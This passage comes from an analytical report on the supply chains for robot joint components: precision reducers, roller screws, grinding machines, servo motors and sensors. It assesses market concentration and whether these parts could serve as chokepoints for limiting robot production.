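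A planetary roller screw competes with the ball screw, in which steel balls run in the groove between a screw and a nut. Each ball touches the groove at only a few points. Threaded rollers touch the screw and nut along many threads at once, which spreads the force over more steel. The rollers have to circle the screw without creeping along the nut, and this works only if the number of separate threads wound around the screw, $n$, fits the diameters of the screw and the rollers:

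$$n = \frac{d_{\text{screw}}}{d_{\text{roller}}} + 2.$$

A screw three times as thick as its rollers needs five threads. If it moves the nut 5 millimetres per turn, as in the earlier example of a humanoid limb, neighbouring grooves are 1 millimetre apart.

### What makes them hard to produce

If a robot's shoulder is off by one arc-minute (a sixtieth of a degree), a hand 70 centimetres away is off by 0.2 millimetres, which is accurate enough for a lot of assembly work. But at the rim of a reducer 60 millimetres across, one arc-minute is only 9 micrometres, about an eighth of the width of a human hair. Tooth errors, play in the bearings and later wear must together stay within this distance. Even workshop temperature matters, since 100 millimetres of steel grows by about 1.2 micrometres for each degree Celsius of warming.

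The parts must also be hard enough to resist wear. Makers harden steel by heating and then quickly cooling it, which can warp it by more than the permitted error. So they then grind the RV discs, crankshafts and screw threads with an abrasive wheel that removes a few micrometres at a time. If the cranks in an RV reducer are off-centre by different amounts, they work against one another. In a roller screw, a thread a few micrometres out of place carries no load until the threads beside it have deformed, so those threads wear out early.

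Humanoid Guide's *The Humanoid Actuation Report*, a market study, attributes the small number of roller-screw suppliers to one grinding operation, most likely grinding the thread inside the nut. The grinding wheel sits on the end of a thin shaft so that it can fit into the nut's narrow hole, and the shaft bends when the wheel presses on the steel.

The main problem for the strain-wave cup is fatigue. The oval plug bends every part of the cup's wall twice per turn. At 3,000 turns a minute, that is 360,000 bends an hour, or more than 10 million in 28 hours. Steel can survive this almost indefinitely if the stress stays low enough, but a scratch or small impurity can start a crack. Bending stress rises in proportion to the wall's thickness, so a thicker wall isn't a simple solution, while a thinner one bends more easily but can't transmit as much torque.

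Proving that a reducer will last 10,000 hours takes 14 months of continuous testing. Engineers can shorten the test by overloading the reducer. The life of its bearing falls with roughly the cube of the load, so doubling the load cuts the test to about 52 days. Overloading is a less reliable test of the cup, because it can start cracks that would never appear in normal use. A new manufacturer may therefore have a reducer that performs well when new long before customers know whether it will last three years.

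### Why estimates of market share disagree

The Harmonic Drive group has about 85 percent of the world market for strain-wave reducers, according to the most often cited figure. Cheung (2025), in *New Gains in PRC Robotics Software & Hardware*, and The Body Problem's *Sinew*, a newsletter essay on robotics and trade, both give this figure for 2023. Both take it from the consultancy HDIN Research, so they count as one estimate.

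Cheung, who writes for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, also credits the Chinese company Leaderdrive with 15 percent of the world market in 2023 and several smaller Chinese companies with 1 to 5 percent each. Together these shares exceed 100 percent. His figures for China make the problem worse. Harmonic Drive had 38 percent of the Chinese market in 2022 and Leaderdrive had 26 percent in 2023, which leaves 36 percent for others. If China accounts for a fraction $c$ of world demand, Harmonic Drive's share of the world market can be at most

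$$1 - 0.15 - 0.36\,c.$$

Harmonic Drive's share could reach 85 percent only if China bought no strain-wave reducers. China installs more than half of the world's industrial robots, so half is a reasonable guess for $c$, its share of world demand for these reducers. Harmonic Drive's share would then be at most 67 percent.

Price differences could explain much of the gap. EVSINT's *Industrial Robot Reducer Comparison*, a weak source published by a robot vendor, puts Leaderdrive's prices 40 to 60 percent below those of comparable Harmonic Drive products. If Harmonic Drive sold 67 percent of the units and its competitors charged half as much, it would earn 80 percent of the revenue. The 85 percent figure may therefore be a share of revenue, while the Chinese figures are shares of units sold. The data are also poor. Cheung takes his Chinese shares from a post on Weibo, a social network, and CSET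 points out that most robot companies deal only with other businesses and see no need to publish what they buy.

For limiting robot production, suppliers' shares of units sold matter more than their shares of revenue. The Herfindahl index, a measure of market concentration, is about 0.75 for strain-wave reducers if Harmonic Drive has 85 percent of the market and Leaderdrive has the rest, but only about 0.48 if Harmonic Drive has 67 percent.

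The group makes reducers at Hotaka and Ariake in Japan, in Beverly, Massachusetts, and in Limburg, Germany. The Body Problem reports that the Ariake plant expanded its capacity to 220,000 units a month in 2022. That is enough for 88,000 to 132,000 humanoids a year with 20 to 30 reducers each, if humanoid makers bought them all. Nobody has published how production divides among the three countries, so it is unclear how much the American and German plants could make if Japan stopped supplying them.

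Nabtesco claims about 60 percent of the world market for RV reducers in medium and large robot joints, a figure Cheung repeats. This share gives a concentration index of at least 0.36, or 0.52 if a single competitor has the rest. Nabtesco also describes itself as the largest maker of cycloidal gears.

Buyers have other suppliers. Sumitomo Drive Technologies' *Robotics* advertises cycloidal reducers for industrial robots, and ASME's *Cycloidal Reducer Technology Provides High-Precision Motion and Positioning Control* describes similar products from the Slovak company Spinea. Nabtesco also competes directly with Harmonic Drive, according to Industrial Technology's *Zero backlash strain wave gears for surgical robots* (2026). But Sumitomo, Nabtesco and Harmonic Drive are all Japanese, so a decision by the Japanese government would affect all three.

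### How far China has caught up

Chinese planners identified this dependence early. In a 2016 document cited in Cheung's (2025) testimony to a commission of the US Congress, the Chinese government called for breakthroughs in reducers, precision motors and sensors. It wanted Chinese companies to supply 70 percent of key robot components by 2025.

They supplied about 30 percent, according to *Made in China 2025*, a report by the same commission's staff (Blaugher, Gordon and Dagher-Margosian, 2025). The report adds that China imports 70 percent of its actuators and 90 percent of its ball screws. Other writers often quote these two figures without mentioning that the report gives them as examples of *advanced* components. China is 80 to 90 percent self-sufficient in mid-tier ones, so a robot maker that could manage with mid-tier gears would be much less exposed to a cut-off than the figures suggest.

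The figure for ball screws may also include screws that foreign companies make inside China. Elsewhere in the report, Blaugher and colleagues write that foreign companies *control* 90 percent of China's market for high-end ball screws. Cheung likewise says that Germany's Schaeffler and Japan's THK and NSK hold 90 percent of that market. If those companies supply it from factories in China, an export ban would stop only any parts and machines that the factories import, not the screws.

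China has made the most progress in strain-wave reducers. Leaderdrive's share of the Chinese market roughly tripled between 2018 and 2023, to 26 percent, and The Body Problem cites an estimate that it has since passed 30 percent. EVSINT reports that Chinese brands supply more than 35 percent of the strain-wave reducers in robots assembled in China. It also rates Leaderdrive's products as free of play as mid-range Japanese ones, but low play in a new reducer is little evidence of its fatigue life. Smaller makers are growing too. Han's Motion made over 80,000 units in 2023, enough for about 3,000 to 4,000 humanoids.

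The evidence on RV reducers is contradictory. The chief scientist of Chietom, a Chinese manufacturer with government backing, says that China makes more than 80 percent of them. This seems inconsistent with Nabtesco's 60 percent share of the world market, unless he means only the reducers used in China or is counting foreign-owned factories there. China's robot standards committee acknowledged in a 2024 white paper that the country still relied on foreign suppliers. Zhejiang Shuanghuan, which leads a government project to make both types of reducer in China, reportedly supplies Tesla's Optimus and the Unitree G1, a small Chinese humanoid.

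China is further behind in roller screws. Four out of five planetary roller screws sold there in 2023 were imported. OODA Loop's *Where China Leads and Lags in Humanoid Joint Architecture* rates Chinese companies as excellent at rotary actuators but still behind in the most precise roller screws, and describes this lag as an obstacle to humanoids for industrial work. At least one Chinese company, Xinjian Transmission, now reportedly supplies roller screws for Optimus, so the 2023 figure is probably out of date.

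China's large home market and its car industry should both help Chinese makers. A large market brings orders big enough to justify new production lines, but it may not be enough by itself. South Korea has more robots per worker than any other country, yet it reportedly makes only about 40 percent of its robot materials and components. McKinsey's *China’s humanoid robot edge* finds that many important humanoid components overlap with those of electric cars, which gives China a significant share of capacity for several of them. MERICS's *Embodied AI* describes China's robot hardware supply chain as rapidly becoming more domestic.

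### Grinding machines compared with lithography machines

A country that can't buy reducers can try to make them if it can buy the machines needed to do so. If gear-grinding machines were as hard to replace as ASML's EUV lithography machines, Japan and Europe could keep China dependent for a long time.

Cheung reports that China imports around 90 percent of its equipment for making RV reducers, mostly from Japan. Chinese companies hold over 99 percent of the domestic market for the simplest computer-controlled machine tools, but held only 16 percent of the market for the most advanced ones in 2022, up from 8 percent in 2018. Blaugher and colleagues report that Japan's Fanuc and Mitsubishi and Germany's Siemens hold 69 percent of China's market for computer-controlled machines. That figure probably describes controllers rather than whole machines, because all three companies are best known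 in this field for the electronic controllers that guide the tools. A Japanese export ban could still affect Chinese-built grinders that use Japanese controllers.

Precision grinding machines make ball screws, but they also need precise ball screws and spindles to position their own grinding wheels. A country cut off from both machines and screws would have to improve each using imperfect versions of the other. China wanted to make 80 percent of these screws and spindles itself by 2025 but missed the target. Chinese toolmakers are also short of money. Local governments moved subsidies from machine tools to robots, several toolmakers went bankrupt, and the industry's profits fell by 77 percent in 2024.

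The comparison with lithography is still weak, because no single company or country makes all the machines. Reishauer in Switzerland, Klingelnberg and Kapp Niles in Germany, Gleason in the United States and Kashifuji in Japan all sell machines for cutting or grinding gears. A ban would work only if several governments agreed to it, and each would have exporters asking for exceptions. The machines also have many customers outside robotics. Electric car makers grind gears to keep them quiet, so a robot company could get a car-parts supplier to grind its gears. Some manufacturers now skip grinding and cut the hardened steel directly, a method called hard turning.

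American trade figures are weak evidence of who can make a machine that grinds the inside of a roller-screw nut to within a few micrometres. The Body Problem compares the roughly $1.1 billion worth of grinding machines that American factories make each year with imports of only about $140 million, and concludes that the country has a manufacturing base with no equivalent in advanced chips. But the average imported machine costs $608, and 99 percent of the imported machines are simple sharpening machines.

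Russia's experience suggests that a ban on selling machine tools to China would not stop all of them from getting through. Many European companies stopped supplying Russia in 2022, and China then replaced the EU as Russia's main source of machine tools. Between January 2023 and July 2024, 62 percent of Russia's imports of computer-controlled machines came from China, some of them from Chinese subsidiaries of European manufacturers. China would not have a comparable alternative supplier, but European and Japanese toolmakers have factories there, and it could buy through third countries.

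A ban would also be slow to reduce existing production. A grinding machine can last 20 years or more, so a factory that could buy no new ones would lose only about 5 percent of its capacity a year. The ban could do more to limit growth. If reducer production doubles every year and each machine makes the same number of parts, factories need as many new machines each year as they already have. A ban might therefore be useful to governments that want to slow the robot buildout without closing existing factories.

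Ordinary machine tools aren't enough to make the best reducers and roller screws, but the specialised tools come from an old, international industry, and China is slowly learning to build them. A determined effort to do so would probably take years, rather than the decades that EUV lithography took.

### Are reducers a chokepoint?

American policy writers disagree on this, partly because they are considering different buyers. Cheung describes precision machine tools and high-end ball screws as persistent chokepoints for Chinese robot makers. He expects the West to lose its lead in the medium to long term unless governments restrict China's access to leading technology.

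Emerson Alden reports that he and Amelia Michael, a colleague at the Foundation for American Innovation, argued in a recent paper that precision reducers are not a bottleneck in the Western supply chain. The paper is probably the foundation's *The State of Industrial Robotics* (2026), which finds that China doesn't control most major robot components and that robot makers can usually buy them from the United States, Japan, Europe or other allied suppliers. It also warns that Chinese suppliers are growing quickly and charge much less. *Section 232 National Security Investigation of Imports of Robotics and Industrial Machinery* (2025), a comment by the American think tank FDD, similarly describes China's role in US supply chains for industrial robots as minor now but likely to grow steeply.

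These claims are compatible, because Japan could withhold the best reducers from China but China couldn't withhold them from the West. The case against calling reducers a chokepoint therefore concerns American vulnerability. Reducers could still help limit world production, because an agreement between Japan and China would cover most of the supply of strain-wave reducers. Neither country could limit production alone, because Chinese makers would gain customers if only Japan cut its output, and Harmonic Drive would gain them if only China did.

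The Body Problem argues that cost is the real constraint on American robot makers. Tesla could buy Japanese reducers but reportedly buys Chinese ones. According to the essay, which relies on press reports, analysts and Chinese financial media, Leaderdrive supplies strain-wave reducers for Optimus, Tuopu rotary joints and Sanhua linear actuators. Chinese media put Sanhua's order at $685 million, which Tesla has not confirmed. Tuopu and Sanhua buy many of their most precise parts from Japan and Europe. One Optimus joint can therefore depend on exporters in both China and Japan, and either government could delay its production.

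Chinese suppliers are also moving production abroad. In February 2026, Thailand's investment board approved factories for five of them: Sanhua, Tuopu, Xinjian Transmission, Bete Technology and Xusheng. A reducer made in Thailand doesn't need a Chinese export licence just because a Chinese company owns the factory, although China could still restrict the materials and machines that the factory imports. If countries agreed to limit robot production, each new host country would have to take part, and inspectors would have to visit each new factory. There are still few of these plants, and inspectors could include them much more easily while they are being built than after production has spread to several more countries.

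Other robot makers are reducing their dependence on specialist suppliers. Figure, an American humanoid company, designs its own actuators and says it can scale its factory to 100,000 robots and 3 million actuators. Boston Dynamics is developing actuators with Hyundai Mobis, a large maker of car parts. Both approaches still require precise gears and the machines that make them, but inspectors could no longer count joints by monitoring a few specialist suppliers.

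### Designing the gears out

A designer who can't get strain-wave reducers has several alternatives. RoboticsTomorrow's *Joint actuators* (2025) reports that most humanoid makers have settled on strain-wave reducers for the arms, while others use cycloidal reducers or quasi-direct drive. There is no consensus for the legs, where companies offer strain-wave, planetary and RV reducers as well as screws. Humanoid Guide describes strain-wave, planetary, cycloidal and quasi-direct drives as all widely used, each suited to different parts of the body.

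Cycloidal reducers are the easiest replacement for strain-wave reducers in terms of performance, since they are stiff and have very little play. They are usually heavier, which matters in a robot's wrist, and they require the same kind of grinding. Switching to them would help a robot maker whose supplier of strain-wave reducers had stopped delivering, but not one whose country had lost access to precision machine tools.

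Planetary gears are much easier to make. A central gear drives several others around the inside of a toothed ring, and if the central gear has $Z_s$ teeth and the ring has $Z_r$, the ratio is

$$N = 1 + \frac{Z_r}{Z_s}.$$

One stage of planetary gears gives a ratio of up to about 10:1, and two stages in a row can give 100:1. Their weakness is play, because ordinary gear teeth need a small gap to turn freely. The first industrial robots used planetary gears, but makers switched to other types because they couldn't reduce the play enough. Ten arc-minutes of play at the shoulder would let the hand move by 2 millimetres, which is too much for fitting a small bearing but acceptable for carrying a box. A robot can correct some of the error with a camera or a second position sensor, and better software will let robots do more tasks with imprecise gears.

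Quasi-direct drive needs more magnet material, and it draws more current to hold a heavy load still, which heats the motor. Many Chinese humanoid makers already choose it anyway, so doing without a precision reducer may be no disadvantage in robots that walk, perform and carry light loads. It is a disadvantage in robots for precise or heavy work, which are also the ones that could replace the most human labour.

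Roller screws are even easier to leave out of a humanoid, because a designer can give the knee a rotary actuator instead. They have an advantage in legs that carry heavy loads, because they produce more force for their weight. *Humanoid Robot Actuators*, a guide from the actuator seller Firgelli, lists planetary roller screws at 3,500 to 5,000 newtons per kilogram of actuator and the best ball screws at 2,000 to 3,500. A Chinese robot maker cut off from roller screws might not be able to get high-end ball screws either, since Schaeffler, THK and NSK dominate China's market for them.

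Industrial arms have fewer alternatives to precision reducers than humanoids do. About 95 percent of their joints use cycloidal or strain-wave gears, and a welding or assembly robot is of little use if its hand is 2 millimetres out of place. A shortage of reducers would therefore cut production of industrial arms more than production of humanoids, although most people who want a limit are mainly concerned about humanoids. Arms still matter to the robot buildout because robot factories use them. Building robots with other robots would probably require many accurate arms, at least until the robots doing the work could measure and correct their own errors.

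### Reducers and roller screws on the scorecard

A cap on reducers would limit robot production with a much smaller cut in total output than a cap on magnet metals would. The industrial arms expected in 2026 have 4 to 4.6 million joints, of which about a fifth, or 800,000 to 900,000, use strain-wave reducers. The 50,000 humanoids projected for that year would need another 1 to 1.5 million if every joint used one. Many humanoids use fewer, however, and makers of chip-manufacturing equipment and medical devices also buy strain-wave reducers. If humanoids took a quarter of the world's output of these reducers, a general cap would have to cut that output by 75 percent to be sure of limiting humanoids. For light rare earths, the corresponding cut is more than 99.9 percent.

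Robot makers would also have to pay more to outbid other buyers for precision reducers than for dysprosium. Reducers make up roughly a quarter of the material cost of an industrial robot, so doubling their price would raise that cost by about 25 percent. They would also be harder to stockpile or smuggle. A full set for ten thousand humanoids is 200,000 to 300,000 reducers, each large enough to carry a serial number, while the dysprosium for the same robots weighs about half a tonne.

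It is uncertain how long buyers would take to replace lost suppliers. If Chinese makers had to raise their share of the domestic strain-wave reducer market from 35 to 90 percent, and it grew as fast as Leaderdrive's share did between 2018 and 2023, they would need a little over four years. But a cut-off would raise prices and bring in government money, so one to two years seems more likely for reducers of adequate quality. RV reducers and roller screws would probably take longer because China has fewer of the machines that make them. Western buyers cut off from China would only have to wait for Japanese and European suppliers to expand.

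| Question | Strain-wave reducers | RV reducers | Planetary roller screws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can inspectors find it? | Perhaps ten plants for 90% of output, mainly in Japan and China | Few large makers, but number of plants unclear | Specialist plants; no reliable count |
| Can a holder keep it from others? | Fairly well; robots need many, and each can carry a serial number | Better still, because they are larger | Fairly well, except inside finished actuators |
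| Does counting it limit the product? | Ratio of 1.5 among humanoids with a full set; no ceiling on those without | Good for industrial arms, poor for humanoids | Poor; many humanoids have none |
| How concentrated is supply? | Herfindahl index 0.48–0.75 by company | 0.36–0.52 by company | No reliable world shares |
| Is it necessary? | Little extra cost to omit in light humanoids; hard to omit in precise arms | Hard to omit in heavy industrial arms | Easy to omit, except in legs for heavy loads |
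| Who else needs it? | Chip-making equipment, medical devices; robots probably a large share | Mostly industrial robots | Aerospace and factory machinery |
| How soon can buyers replace it? | China: perhaps 12–24 months | China: perhaps 24–36 months | China: perhaps 24–48 months |
| Who holds it, and do they want restraint? | Japan and increasingly China, both large robot makers | Japan, with China growing | Europe and Japan, with China growing |

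## Servo motors, drives and sensors

Many more companies make a joint's motor, drive electronics and position sensor than make its precision reducer. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* rates the risk of a supply bottleneck as low for motors, power electronics, cameras and lidar; medium for encoders and inertial sensors; and high for force and touch sensors. These ratings mainly reflect whether suppliers can expand as fast as robot makers want, not whether anyone could withhold the parts or robots could do without them.

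### How a joint corrects its own errors

A servo is a motor that works in a loop with a position sensor. The robot's main computer sends a commanded angle $\theta^*$, the encoder measures the actual angle $\theta$, and the drive converts the difference into a current $i$:

$$\omega^* = K_p(\theta^* - \theta), \qquad \tau^* = K_v(\omega^* - \omega), \qquad i = \frac{\tau^*}{K_t}.$$

The drive sets a target speed $\omega^*$ equal to $K_p$ times the error in angle, and a target torque $\tau^*$ equal to $K_v$ times the error in speed. It then supplies a current of $\tau^*/K_t$, where $K_t$ is the motor's torque per ampere. Engineers tune $K_p$ and $K_v$ for each joint.

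With $K_p$ at 20 per second, a forearm 1 degree short of its target position gets a target speed of 20 degrees a second. If the motor follows closely, the error shrinks by almost two-thirds every twentieth of a second. Drives usually also add a term that grows while an error persists, because otherwise a constant load such as gravity would leave the arm slightly too low.

A servo's control loop works only if its measurements are recent. When an encoder's readings arrive late, the motor corrects an error that has already changed, and the joint can start to shake. A part that is accurate enough for a slow machine may therefore be unsuitable for a robot that has to balance.

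### Motors for arms, humanoid joints and hands

Industrial servo motors come as complete units with a housing, shaft, bearings and encoder. The main suppliers to Chinese factories are Inovance of China, Siemens of Germany, and Yaskawa, Panasonic and Mitsubishi of Japan. *2023年中国工业自动化&工业机器人市场分析及2024年预测* (Wang, 2023), a presentation by the market-research firm MIR, shows that local brands raised their share of the Chinese market from 39.3 percent in 2020 to 55.8 percent in the first nine months of 2023. That gain came entirely from Japanese and Korean brands, while European and American brands kept about 18 percent. The shares of individual companies match these totals only if "local" includes Delta of Taiwan, which had 5.6 percent, so mainland companies had about half the market.

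Inovance's share of the Chinese market rose from 21.5 percent in 2022 to 32 percent in the first half of 2025, according to 赵's *工控龙头地位稳固，看好公司 AI、人形机器人零部件业务发展* (2025). The *2026 年半年度报告* (2026) of 汇川技术 (Inovance) gives 35.2 percent for the first half of 2026. XINJE (2025), the second-largest mainland brand, reports only 3.67 percent for 2024. If Inovance's competitors have all lost share proportionally since 2023, the Herfindahl index for the Chinese market is about 0.15, equivalent to six or seven suppliers of equal size.

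Inovance sells to more than 40 industries, including textiles, printing, battery production and machine tools. It sells mostly through distributors, who could pass motors on to a robot maker without Inovance knowing.

Its servo sales of about 4.8 billion yuan in the first half of 2026 imply a Chinese market of 13.6 billion yuan, if nearly all of those sales were in China. Chinese customers bought 189,000 industrial robots in the same period. At six motors per robot and an assumed 2,000 yuan for each motor and its drive, robots would account for about a sixth of the market. A general cap on servos would then have to cut output by 83 percent to guarantee a limit on robot production. Robots' true share is probably lower, because some robot makers, including Yaskawa and Fanuc, make their own motors.

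A frameless torque motor consists only of a motor's two working rings, one with copper windings and one with magnets. The robot maker builds them into the joint, which saves the weight of a second housing and set of bearings. Cheung names Kollmorgen and Moog in the United States and TQ-Group in Germany as the leading makers, and HeTai, Kinco, Han's Motor and Haozhi as Chinese competitors. Surgical robots and aerospace equipment also use these motors.

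Frameless motors require careful winding and assembly, but many companies can do this. Tesla designs its own. Electric-car suppliers already wind motors in large numbers. Inovance alone delivered about 500,000 car drive units in the first half of 2026. RoboticsTomorrow reported in June 2025 that dozens of Chinese suppliers had begun selling complete humanoid joints off the shelf. Inspectors who watched only the specialist motor makers would miss much of this production.

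The small motors in a robot's fingers are often coreless. In an ordinary motor, copper wire is wound around iron teeth, which pull on the magnets and make the torque uneven. A coreless motor has a self-supporting basket of copper wire, so it turns smoothly and can start and stop very quickly. Winding thin wire into a basket that keeps its shape at high speed takes special machines and experience. The other main customers for coreless motors are makers of medical devices and precision instruments.

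Maxon of Switzerland, Faulhaber of Germany and Portescap of the United States have more than 70 percent of the world market for coreless motors, according to Cheung. His source dates from January 2025, so the figure is for 2024 at the latest. He also writes, citing sources from March 2025, that Chinese companies supply over half of their home market, but this seems to cover coreless and frameless motors together. Even if it covered coreless motors alone, both figures could be true if China bought less than 60 percent of the world's supply. Cheung gives no earlier shares for either type, so the change since 2020 is unclear. At the end of 2024, China's robot standards committee still described coreless motors as a critical technology to master.

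Humanoid hands could create large demand for small motors. Cheung counts 12 coreless motors in each hand of Tesla's Optimus, while McKinsey counts 50 actuators in both hands of the third-generation version, compared with 28 in the rest of its body. The 50,000 humanoids projected for 2026 would need 1.2 to 2.5 million hand motors if they all had such hands. But a humanoid with simple grippers needs only two hand motors, so the number of coreless motors is a poor guide to the number of robots.

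Drives are easier to make than motors because any competent electronics factory can assemble their circuit boards. Specialist suppliers include Elmo, Novanta and Synapticon. According to McKinsey, China has 30 percent of the capacity for driver boards and power electronics, Japan 20 percent and South Korea 15 percent.

### Encoders

An optical encoder shines light through a glass disc with fine lines around its edge and counts the lines as they pass. Its accuracy is limited by how well the disc is centred. If the disc is off-centre by $e$ and the lines are at a radius $r$, the angle can be wrong by up to $e/r$ radians. An offset of 10 micrometres at a radius of 20 millimetres gives an error of up to 0.03 degrees, which moves a hand 70 centimetres from the joint by a third of a millimetre. The best encoders for machine tools are many times more accurate, and making them requires expensive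 equipment to mark and centre the discs.

Robot makers can avoid much of this difficulty. A second reader on the opposite side of the disc has the opposite error, so averaging the two readings cancels most of it. Engineers can also use one good encoder to measure the errors of thousands of cheap ones, and store the corrections for each in its drive.

A 100:1 reducer also shrinks a half-degree error at the motor to 0.005 degrees at the joint, or 0.06 millimetres at the hand. A magnetic encoder, often a single chip that senses a small magnet on the shaft, can measure the motor's angle to within half a degree. Many joints have a second encoder on the output side. It measures the joint directly, so the reducer doesn't shrink its errors, and precise robots often need a more accurate encoder there.

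Foreign companies, led by Tamagawa Seiki of Japan and Heidenhain of Germany, supply nearly half of China's encoders, according to Cheung. Changchun Yuheng Optics, the largest Chinese maker, has about 9 percent. McKinsey puts China's share of the world's capacity for encoders and position sensors at 40 percent, Japan's at 30 and Germany's at 15. These shares give a concentration index by country of 0.27 to 0.30, far below the 0.89 for magnets. Neither source gives a share for 2020. Encoders are also used in machine tools, lifts and almost every industrial servo motor.

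### Sensors for force, touch and balance

A six-axis force sensor in a robot's wrist or ankle measures force and torque in three directions each. Its metal body has thin beams that bend very slightly under load, and gauges on the beams convert the bending into six electrical signals $v$. A sideways push also disturbs the gauges meant for other directions, so the sensor calculates the load $F$ as

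$$F = Cv,$$

where $C$ is a table of 36 numbers. The maker finds them by applying known loads to the sensor in many directions. Every sensor needs its own table, because no two sets of gauges sit in exactly the same place. McKinsey attributes the supply risk partly to this calibration, which makers have automated only to a limited extent and which needs precise equipment that few companies have. The car and consumer-electronics industries offer little help, since they hardly use such sensors.

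ATI Industrial Automation, an American company, leads the world market for six-axis sensors. Chinese makers have grown quickly. Cheung reports that Kunwei's sensors cost 30 percent less than ATI's equivalents. He also reports that Link-touch, another Chinese company, had over 70 percent of China's market for six-axis sensors in humanoids in 2024, and shipped 70,000 units in the first half of 2025, over 95 percent of Chinese shipments.

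The figure of 70,000 looks too high for humanoids alone. At four sensors each, that would equip 17,500 robots, but China made only 12,800 humanoids in 2025, according to MERICS. Link-touch may be counting simpler torque sensors, or sensors for other kinds of robot. Either way, if it calibrates and ships nearly 400 sensors a day, calibration isn't much of an obstacle to larger production.

Tactile sensors measure pressure, and sometimes temperature, at a robot's fingertips. American companies lead, but Chinese start-ups, including PaXini and Tashan, are catching up. The sensors come mostly from young companies and research groups and have no common design, so McKinsey considers large-scale supply uncertain. The lack of a common design also makes them hard to limit, because officials would struggle to define what they were counting. One design uses a small camera to record how a soft fingertip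 deforms, replacing a scarce sensor with a very common one.

An inertial unit measures rotation and acceleration so that a robot can balance. Its estimate of tilt drifts as small errors in measured rotation add up, but the robot can regularly correct it using the direction of gravity. Bosch, STMicroelectronics and TDK make inertial chips in huge numbers for phones and cars. Some are too slow or drift too much for a walking robot, so humanoid makers have to select and test them carefully. Aerospace versions are much harder to make, and governments already restrict their export because they can guide missiles, but a walking robot doesn't need their accuracy.

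### Cameras and lidar

Cameras are the clearest example of a commodity component. Sony of Japan leads in image sensors, ahead of South Korea's Samsung, and the Chinese-owned OmniVision is another large supplier. Phone makers buy several billion cameras a year, while 50,000 humanoids with two to four cameras each need at most 200,000.

Lidar is more concentrated, and the Chinese companies Hesai and RoboSense lead the world market for cars. MERICS notes that robot makers can reuse lidar and cameras developed for self-driving. But most robots can do without lidar, because two cameras can estimate distance from the difference between their images. If the cameras are a distance $b$ apart, with focal length $f$ in pixels, an error of $\Delta d$ pixels in matching the images gives an error in distance of

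$$\Delta z \approx \frac{z^2\,\Delta d}{f\,b}.$$

Two cameras 6 centimetres apart, with a focal length of 600 pixels and a matching error of a quarter of a pixel, measure distance with an error of 7 millimetres at 1 metre and 17 centimetres at 5 metres. Lidar is typically accurate to a few centimetres at either distance. Cameras are therefore good enough for handling nearby objects, but worse than lidar for moving fast through a large warehouse. Warehouses can also use robots that navigate by reading printed markers on the floor, as many mobile robots do.

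### Measuring force without a force sensor

A robot maker that can't get torque sensors can estimate a joint's torque from the motor current, which the drive already measures. In the elbow described earlier, with its 100:1 reducer and 75 percent efficiency, a current that produces 1 newton-metre at the motor produces 75 newton-metres at the joint when the arm is lifting a load.

When a load pushes the joint backwards, friction in the gears helps the motor resist. If the efficiency is the same in both directions, the motor can then withstand 100/0.75, or 133 newton-metres, at the same current. In a joint that is standing still, friction can act in either direction, so the true torque could be anywhere between 75 and 133 newton-metres. A torque sensor on the output side of the gears avoids this problem and is typically accurate to within a percent or two of its full range.

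Light contact is harder still to detect. If friction absorbs 0.02 newton-metres at the motor, that is equivalent to 2 newton-metres at the elbow, so a hand 35 centimetres away could push with about 6 newtons, roughly the weight of a 600-gram object, before the motor current reliably showed the contact. The current can therefore be used to detect a collision with a person, but not to feel whether a small plug has gone into its socket.

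Software can learn how friction varies with speed and temperature, which removes much of the error while the joint moves steadily. It helps less when the joint stops or reverses.

A designer can also change the hardware. The range narrows to 75 to 83 newton-metres in the quasi-direct version of the same elbow, which has a 7.9 newton-metre motor, a 10:1 ratio and 95 percent efficiency. Encoders on both sides of a reducer can instead measure how far the load twists it. If the reducer has a stiffness of 10,000 newton-metres per radian, a reading accurate to 0.01 degrees gives the torque to within about 2 newton-metres, apart from errors caused by play. The same robot can therefore work without the force sensor or without the second encoder, but losing both would restrict it to less delicate work.

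### Motors and sensors on the scorecard

China's servo industry gives the best evidence of replacement time. If local brands other than Inovance have kept their 2023 share, Chinese suppliers now have about 62 percent of the home market. They would have to expand output by 45 percent to reach 90 percent of current supply. Inovance's general automation sales, which include servos, grew by about 36 percent in the year to mid-2026 while the company added production lines and shifts. Replacing foreign suppliers might therefore take about a year. The other replacement times in the tables are rougher guesses.

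| Question | Industrial servo motors | Frameless motors | Coreless motors | Drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can inspectors find it? | Dozens of plants | Dozens, including robot makers' own | Perhaps 10–20 specialist plants | Too many plants to watch |
| Can a holder keep it from others? | Poorly; distributors resell them | Partly; many fit only one joint design | Poorly; very small | Poorly |
| Does counting it limit the product? | Fairly well for arms; ratio about 1.75 | Ratio of 1.5 among humanoids that use them | Badly; hands vary too much | About as well as motors |
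| How concentrated is supply? | About 0.15 by company in China | No reliable shares | At least 0.16 by company | At least 0.15 by country |
| Is it necessary? | Yes, but brands are interchangeable after some redesign | Housed motors add weight | Other small motors run less smoothly | Yes, but easy to design |
| Who else needs it? | Over 40 industries; robots at most about a sixth in China | Surgical robots, aerospace | Medical devices, instruments | Most machines with electric motors |
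| How soon can buyers replace it? | China: about 12 months | 6–12 months | China: 12–24 months | 3–6 months if chips are available |
| Who holds it, and do they want restraint? | China, Japan, Germany; all large robot users | United States, Germany, China | Switzerland, Germany, United States | No small group |

| Question | Encoders | Six-axis force sensors | Tactile sensors | Inertial units | Cameras | Lidar |
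|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can inspectors find it? | Dozens of plants | A few specialist plants | Scattered start-ups | Few chip plants, vast output | Few chip plants, vast output | A few large plants |
| Can a holder keep it from others? | Poorly | Fairly well; each has its own calibration | Poorly | Very poorly | Very poorly | Partly |
| Does counting it limit the product? | Partly; one or two per joint | Badly; many robots need none | No common unit | No; phones have them too | No | No; many robots need none |
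| How concentrated is supply? | 0.27–0.30 by country | About 0.90 by company in China's humanoid market, if the data are right | Low | No reliable shares | No reliable shares | High for China in cars |
| Is it necessary? | Yes, but cheap ones often suffice | Only for delicate or precise work | Only for delicate work | Yes, for balance | Usually | Rarely |
| Who else needs it? | Machine tools, lifts, servo motors | Factory arms, surgical robots | Medical devices, prosthetic hands | Phones, cars | Phones, cars | Cars |
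| How soon can buyers replace it? | Under 12 months for most robots | 6–12 months | 6–12 months, or omit | Under 6 months | Under 6 months | Under 12 months, or use cameras |
| Who holds it, and do they want restraint? | China, Japan, Germany | United States, China | United States, China | Europe, Japan, United States | Japan, South Korea, China | China |

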